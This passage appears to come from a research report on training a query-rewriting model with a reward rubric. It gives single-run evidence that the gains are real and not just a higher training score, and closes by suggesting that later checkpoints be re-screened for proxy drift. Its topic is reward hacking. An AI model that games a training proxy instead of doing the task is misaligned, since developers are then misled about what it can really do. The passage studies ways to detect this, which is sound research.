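Two further checks suggest that the rubric improved the queries and not just the training score. Two language models not used in the reward rated the final answers, and their average rating rose from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also trained models on the top ten results and tested them on the top three. Queries from the model trained without the rubric found the answer 69.0% of the time, less often than the original question did, while training with the rubric raised this to about 73.6%. Each figure comes from a single run.

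A screen covers only the starting model. Repeating it on samples from later checkpoints can show whether new ties have appeared or the proxy agrees less with the real goal, before training continues with the same reward.
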